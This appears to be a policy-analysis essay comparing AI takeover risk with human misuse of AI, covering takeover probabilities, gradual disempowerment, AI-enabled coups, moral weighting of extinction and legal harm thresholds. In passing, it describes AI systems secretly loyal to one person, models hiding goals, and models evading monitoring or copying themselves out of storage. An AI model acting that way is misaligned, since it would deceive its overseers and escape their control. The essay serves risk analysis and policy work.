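A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. Soares is much more pessimistic. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* summarises his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that everyone's death is close to guaranteed if anyone builds superintelligent AI. The critique's own estimate is 2.6% for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". The two estimates differ partly because the book's claim covers only death and assumes that someone builds superintelligence, while the 2.6% doesn't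 assume this and also covers people who live on without power.

The probabilities of Carlsmith's first five premises multiply to a 5.4% chance of AI takeover. If a quarter of those takeovers lead to extinction, as Greenblatt's figures imply, the chance of extinction through takeover is about 1.4%. At Righetti's rate of one epidemic per hundred years, lone attackers would match that probability if 3% of their epidemics ended in extinction.

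Switching from permanent outcomes to extinction therefore cuts the break-even value of k from 12% to 3%. The 5% ceiling on k from Righetti's range of death tolls is no longer enough to settle the ranking, because it is above 3%, but it is far too high as a ceiling for extinction. Takeover probably still ranks above misuse by lone attackers, but by a smaller margin.

(The two definitions of takeover don't quite match. Greenblatt leaves out power that AI systems gain through payment or trade if they largely keep their side of the deals, while Carlsmith allows for mainly peaceful routes. Peaceful takeovers would presumably kill fewer people, so 25% may be too high for Carlsmith's cases. Greenblatt also counts an extinction that comes up to 300 years after the takeover.)

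His average also allows a rough estimate for the level between a large disaster and extinction, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. If takeovers kill half of humanity on average, at least 44% of them must pass that threshold. The minimum comes from a case in which 44% of takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill just under a tenth:

0.44 × 100% + 0.56 × 10% ≈ 50%

On Carlsmith's numbers, that puts the probability of a takeover with this many deaths somewhere between 2.4% and 5.4%, ignoring the usual five-year limit. If the probability is near 2.4%, a forecast that covers only mass death would leave out more than half of the takeovers.

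### Losing control without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI plotting to take over. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that need weakens, and so does the influence people have through work, voting and consumer choice.

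When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to regain it in the others. People who no longer earn much have less influence over politics, so they can't easily vote for rules that would restore their place in the economy. AI-generated media may also change what they want or make the new arrangement seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count the result as an existential catastrophe.

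Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence but may be richer than ever, and there might be no unusual deaths. In the absolute case, people may struggle to meet basic needs in an enormously wealthy civilisation, and deaths might follow long after they have lost the power to prevent them.

Solving alignment would not necessarily help. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that civilisation could still head for outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake, even if every AI faithfully served particular people or groups. Each company or government might have good reasons to hand one more decision to AI, because a competitor that did so would pull ahead.

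Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the people in this story are far too passive. All the feedback in it makes matters worse, yet people have often organised against technologies and changed how societies use them. People also respond to what they expect, much as rumours of a bank's failure can cause a run on it. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore set off mass movements or serious conflict well before the loss was complete, and Jedlička expects the path to branch, reverse or jump.

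This makes permanent disempowerment without a struggle less likely, but it could still happen after one. Opponents of AI might lose, and a violent struggle might persuade a government to automate its army faster. Kulveit and colleagues still need to explain why resistance would fail everywhere, because one large country that kept people in charge might show others how to do the same, though it would have to survive competition with countries that hadn't.

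Gradual disempowerment can happen without power-seeking AI, so it falls outside Carlsmith's six premises. It belongs in the last term of Sienicki and Sienicki's identity, which covers permanent outcomes without a catastrophe. If its probability were 3% and nobody died, adding it to Carlsmith's 5.1% would raise the total to 8.1%, but a comparison based on deaths would not change.

Gradual accounts also end at different points. Jedlička discusses a second one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic damage build up until society collapses permanently. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, society may keep running very efficiently without serving people. Evidence that survivors could rebuild after a collapse is relevant to Kasirzadeh's scenario but hardly at all to Kulveit and colleagues'.

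### Misuse that ends in lasting rule

Misuse need not involve an epidemic. People could use AI to take power, and some of them might keep it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group or a single person could seize a state this way. Carried on to a permanent outcome, the chain has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattacks.
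2. A few people gain control of these systems in a way that others can't check.
3. They use the systems to seize a state.
4. That state comes to dominate the rest of the world.
5. Their rule survives its opponents and the deaths of its founders.

The second step is the main new element. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems that obey one person could replace all of them. Forethought gives the example of military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. In some situations, they would carry out an illegal order from the head of state, including one that enabled a coup.

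Loyalties could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace most of the staff with AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to that one person. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next until it reached the systems that run an army. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A third possibility is that a few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to break into military networks or design weapons in secret.

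Seizing a state may not take overwhelming force. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but none led to control of the world. Like the record of epidemics, the record of coups contains many examples of the initial disaster and none of the permanent outcome, so a high probability of a coup doesn't imply a high probability of lasting world rule.

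Forethought's detailed scenarios end with one country under new rulers, and the report covers the fourth step in much less detail. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, Davidson suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. If AI then sped up research enough, that country might gain weapons and industry that no rival could match.

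In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) present arguments for and against the idea that one state could use superintelligence to dominate the others. A state with a decisive lead might replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy under its own control. It might remove the threat of nuclear retaliation by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if they were backed by superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to end any advantage quickly. Rendall and colleagues also warn that mere fear of falling behind could start a war, which would be a different disaster from one state taking control.

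These doubts also apply to AI takeover, but probably with less force. Other governments can threaten the place where a dictator lives with nuclear weapons, but Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI may have no such "return address". Copies of an AI might also be running in many countries before any of them sought power, whereas a human plotter starts in only one. The fourth step therefore looks harder for people than for AI.

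The fifth step used to be almost impossible, because dictators die and their successors quarrel. Forethought thinks AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals and pursue them indefinitely. The founders could pass control of the systems to chosen heirs, which would leave the regime open to disputes and changes of mind. Or they could order the systems to enforce fixed goals and give up their own power to change those goals. That regime would be more durable, and after a generation or two it would look much like rule by AI, except that people would have chosen the goals.

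Forethought's report doesn't estimate the probability of the whole chain, so the numbers below are invented. If an AI-enabled coup in a leading country has a 10% chance, the new rulers then have a 20% chance of dominating the world, and their rule then has a 30% chance of becoming permanent, the whole chain has a 0.6% chance. That is the figure to compare with Carlsmith's 5.1%.

### Whether a few human rulers count

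Under a world dictatorship where one person makes every important decision and nobody else can ever change that, practically everyone is in the same position as under AI rule, even though a human still controls humanity's future. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about "~all of humanity", where "~" means "practically", and a world dictatorship would also disempower practically all of humanity.

A dictator could in principle free everyone, but that possibility adds very little to humanity's potential if the dictator will almost certainly never choose it. The same is true of AI rulers. Carlsmith makes a similar point in a footnote, where he says a very good future is open to a totalitarian regime, or to AI systems in power, only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to him, as something he could do but won't.

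Lasting world rule by a few people belongs at the same endpoint as AI takeover if it, too, covers practically everyone and nobody can realistically reverse it. That excludes a dictatorship in one country, or a world dictatorship that falls apart when its founder dies. Carlsmith's 5.1% doesn't include world rule by a few people, because he leaves out futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

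Sharing an endpoint doesn't make the outcomes equally bad. Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by a human usurper would be worse. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI. People willing to seize the world are also more likely than most to be callous or vengeful, and a human ruler might make disastrous mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid. On the other hand, people know roughly what other people value, and nearly all of them like friendship, love and games, but they know far less about what a future AI would want. A human ruler who already has everything may also have little reason to mistreat anyone.

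Davidson's view relies heavily on the good behavior of current models, which he admits may not carry over to later ones. But it does challenge anyone who gives AI takeover the full 95% at premise 6 and assumes that a human dictatorship would be tolerable, because the same question about the value of the future applies to both.

One chain can also lead into the other. To seize power, a human plotter has to trust AI systems and can't easily use people to oversee them. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would therefore make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. Forethought agrees that a coup might succeed for a while and then give way to an AI takeover. A comparison should count such a future only once, and the simplest rule is to assign it to whoever ends up in control.

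### Which chains make a fair pair

| Outcome | AI acting on its own | People using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control of one state | AI systems seize a state | A small group seizes a state |
| Lasting control of practically everyone | AI takeover | A coup that spreads to the world and outlasts its founders |
| At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | A takeover, or a failed attempt, that kills this many | An epidemic or other attack that kills this many |
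| Extinction | A takeover after which everyone dies | An attack that leaves no survivors |

The second row is the closest match because both the steps and the endpoints are alike. In both columns, someone gains control of very capable systems, uses them to take power, extends that power over the world and then defends it. The estimates can use the same assumptions about when such systems arrive and how well governments guard against them, so there are fewer ways for them to differ unnoticed. Davidson considers the two dangers comparable in importance.

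An epidemic can't appear in that row because it doesn't put anyone in charge. It can be compared with takeover by using extinction or a stated number of deaths as the endpoint, or by counting all permanent outcomes together. If all permanent outcomes count, the misuse total has to include lasting coups as well as epidemics. With k at 1%, lone-attacker epidemics contributed about 0.4% by 2070. To match Carlsmith's 5.1%, all other misuse, including lasting coups, would have to contribute about 4.7 percentage points.

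## Which endpoint to use: moral weight, cost and law

Perhaps the endpoints don't need to match. A homeowner can compare a burst pipe with a house fire, different as they are, by multiplying the probability of each by the cost of the damage. Anyone comparing takeover with misuse could likewise multiply the probability of each by how bad the outcome would be, and compare the results.

The two chains can be compared even if they end at different points, provided each probability is multiplied by the severity of its own endpoint. Suppose a plague has a 20% chance of killing 1 billion people, after which humanity recovers, and an AI takeover has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected death toll is 200 million for the plague and 80 million for the takeover. Multiplying the plague's 20% by 8 billion deaths would give 1.6 billion, eight times the correct figure.

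These totals leave out everyone who would have lived later. Let F be the value of all those future people, measured in present lives. The expected loss from the takeover is then

1% × (8 billion + F)

which equals the plague's 200 million when F is 12 billion. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote a conservative estimate by Bostrom that humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 lives. If each counts as much as a present life, the takeover is 500,000 times as bad as the plague. If each counts for a millionth of a present life, F is 10 billion and the plague is slightly worse. So two people could agree on both probabilities and both death tolls and still rank the dangers in opposite orders.

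Weighting also doesn't remove the need for k, the continuation probability. The example assumed that humanity recovers from the plague. If one such plague in 20 led to extinction instead, the plague and the takeover would each have a 1% risk of extinction, but the plague would have a higher expected death toll, so no value of F could make the takeover worse.

On the central figures, the ranking of takeover and lone attackers doesn't depend on F. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year from lone attackers comes to 540,000 over 45 years. Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance of takeover. If the average takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, the expected toll is about 216 million, or 400 times as high. Lone attackers would have the higher expected toll only if the average takeover killed fewer than 10 million people. That could happen if most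 takeovers were peaceful, but then a count of deaths would leave out most of what makes takeover bad.

### Parfit's two gaps

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known test of how much the future matters. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these from best to worst in that order, so the test is which gap people think is larger. Schubert and colleagues report that Parfit expected most people to choose the gap between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was larger.

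Parfit claimed that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 80 million deaths and the second is 7.92 billion, so judged by deaths alone he is wrong by a factor of 99. His claim makes sense only if the last 80 million deaths also deprive humanity of its future, and that future is worth more than about 7.8 billion present lives.

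Parfit's conclusion also requires the survivors of the 99% war to have a good chance of recovering. If that chance is r, the 99% war destroys a share 1 − r of the future's expected value, and killing the last survivors destroys the remaining r. However valuable the future is, the second gap can't be larger than the first if r is below one half. Someone could share all of Parfit's values and still reject his conclusion because they doubted that 80 million people would rebuild. Rodriguez's work on collapse suggests that they probably would, but the answer still depends heavily on k as well as on moral values.

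### What the public thinks

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which of the two gaps was larger. The table shows how many of them agreed with Parfit.

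| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| With a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survival leads to a very long, much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |
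| Participants in the whole sample | 1,251 | 855 | 196 | 71 |

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims, so they included two versions meant to weaken that focus, one about zebras and one about sterility. Both raised the share who agreed with Parfit, although the sterility version's effect in the American sample was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They also think people neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it.

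The second explanation is less certain than it seems, because participants who got the reminder read that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and go on to a long future, whereas the basic version didn't mention recovery. Some people who read the basic version may have assumed that losing 80% of the population would end civilisation anyway. That would have given them a good reason to choose the first gap, and the reminder would have changed what they expected to happen rather than what they paid attention to.

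The public does care about extinction. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and on average participants thought that work to prevent it deserved funding more than other areas of government, such as education and health care. But most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad unless prompted.

Nearly all the people most likely to write about existential risk see a special loss in the deaths that complete an extinction, but most of their readers don't. If these writers rank risks by permanent outcomes, which is what they care about, readers may take the result as a ranking by how many people would die, which is closer to what readers want to know. The experiments don't show how the public would judge permanent disempowerment, because the worst outcome in every version was the end of a species.

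### If only present people count

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these *person-affecting* views, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who never come into existence lose nothing. The rival *total* view also counts every good life that would have followed. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, explains the difference in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

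Mass-casualty events matter much more relative to extinction on a person-affecting view than on the total view. On a person-affecting view, extinction is 3,200 times as bad as an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, because it kills 3,200 times as many. On the total view, using Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, it is about 4 billion times as bad.

A strict person-affecting view also changes the right endpoint for takeover. If only people now alive matter, AI rule that lasts a century is about as bad as AI rule that lasts forever, since hardly any of them would live longer than that. The word "permanently" in Carlsmith's fifth premise is then almost irrelevant. The relevant probability is that of losing control for at least a lifetime, which must be at least as high as his 40% and might be much higher.

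Leigh finds the strict view hard to believe, and points out that people talk about being good ancestors and parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren's lives. The public seems undecided. Schubert's American participants averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint, when asked whether one more happy person makes the world better.

Economists often settle the weight of the future less openly, through a discount rate. Leigh uses a standard formula for the value of the future:

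W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time t, and ρ is the discount rate on future wellbeing. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, and E is the average over possible outcomes. A plague lowers consumption for a while, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently.

The choice of ρ can give the future enormous or negligible weight. Leigh notes that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. At 1% a year, it is worth about 145. He thinks rates of 3 to 5% make sense for income but lead to conclusions about lives that most people would reject.

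The formula leaves out the harm that matters most to this comparison, permanent disempowerment. S stays at 1 because people survive, so the formula would show no loss if AI systems took control and kept everyone well fed. Using it for takeover requires adding the value of self-government, or of the better future that people could have built.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments may not need to settle any of this before spending money. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the usual methods for judging road safety or pollution rules already justify far more spending on nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Their endpoint is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

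They consider a set of measures for the United States that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

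1. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. A cut of 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans, on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

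About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak part of the argument is the estimated cut of 0.1 points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. With their cautious values for everything else, the measures are not worth the money if the true cut is below about 0.06 points.

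Even Shulman and Thornley's careful paper mixes endpoints. To show that the risk is large, they combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get at least a 17% chance in a century of an event that kills 5 billion people. But Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which people can survive. If only half of those AI catastrophes killed 5 billion people, the total would be about 12.5%. This doesn't affect their conclusion, because their cost-benefit calculation uses an assumed reduction in risk, not the 17%.

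For pandemics, they also make an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. The same argument can't be made for takeover, because there has been no past takeover whose cost could be estimated. Preventing misuse therefore has an advantage in any budget that relies on past losses, whatever the true sizes of the two risks.

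A cost-benefit test favours an endpoint defined by deaths, especially deaths that come soon and among a government's own citizens. Nuclear war therefore ranks higher than it would if the endpoint were defined by permanent outcomes. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely this century as a nuclear war that ends humanity's prospects. Refuges rank lower, because a bunker that lets a few thousand people restart civilisation saves hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges from the money citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

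They expect this policy to reduce existential risk nearly as much as one built around the far future, because the best measures pass either test and because each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose a dangerous outbreak has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of becoming existential, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves the chance of an outbreak removes half a percentage point of risk. A second measure that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming existential then removes only a quarter of a point.

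The argument is persuasive while governments spend little, because cheap measures that help in every respect are still available. It is weaker for takeovers and coups that kill few people. Preventing these saves almost no lives, so a standard calculation would give prevention little value unless it also included what citizens would pay to keep control of their own future.

Leigh describes a similar result for AI alone. In 2025, the economist Charles Jones estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI if future generations counted for nothing. His main estimate was more than 8% of national income a year, and some of his other assumptions gave about 1%.

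### Where laws and companies draw the line

Shulman and Thornley's death threshold for a catastrophe is 100 million times the casualty threshold in California's SB 53. That law, finalized in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

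The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore applies one threshold to both misuse and loss of control, which gives them the same endpoint, though a very low one.

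The number was negotiated. An earlier draft of California's bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act also began at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition and adds that a fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

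| Rules | Threshold of harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Counts as a catastrophic risk at the same threshold; developers must also report any loss of control that kills or injures someone |
| EU code of practice | No minimum number of deaths for loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
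| OpenAI's framework for complying with these rules | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage | Three tiers, which depend on what the model can do |

The reporting rules in both states are broader than the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These rules cover early steps in the takeover chain that a count of deaths would miss.

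The EU's voluntary code depends least on deaths. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to assess four risks, including loss of control, for their most advanced models. It also lists irreversibility among the features that help identify a systemic risk, which brings it closer than the American laws to the idea of a permanent outcome. A company has five days to report that a model has copied itself out of secure storage, and ten days to report a death.

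Thresholds differ between companies and sometimes within one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, repeats the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A 1% chance of reaching the threshold would therefore be far more alarming under the *Preparedness Framework* than under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

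OpenAI uses tiers of capability for loss of control. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies heavily on capability levels, which it sets for misuse, for AI that does AI research, and for misalignment.

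Capability levels are useful because a company can test for them before anything goes wrong. But they come near the start of each chain and don't specify an endpoint. Reaching the top level for both biological weapons and loss of control doesn't make a model equally dangerous in both respects, because the levels don't measure how often the capability would lead to harm or how far the harm would go.

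Thresholds like these suit decisions that need a clear trigger, such as whether a developer must publish a safety plan, add a safeguard or call the authorities. A low trigger makes sense for these decisions, because a report required only after 5 billion deaths would come too late, and small incidents may be the only warning of large ones. But the thresholds can't show which danger deserves more money, because an accident that kills 51 people and the extinction of humanity both count as catastrophic.

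The American definitions also leave out some of the slower routes to a permanent outcome. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a *single incident* that injures 50 people. Both laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so they would not cover a federal government that used AI to concentrate power by legal means. The EU code does name concentration of power as an example of the risks companies should consider beyond the four on its list.

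Publishing probabilities would make the choice of threshold matter more. In February, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It introduces regular reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models. Readers could compare such a figure with Carlsmith's 5% or Righetti's 1% only if the report also specified how many people the harm would affect and whether they could recover from it.
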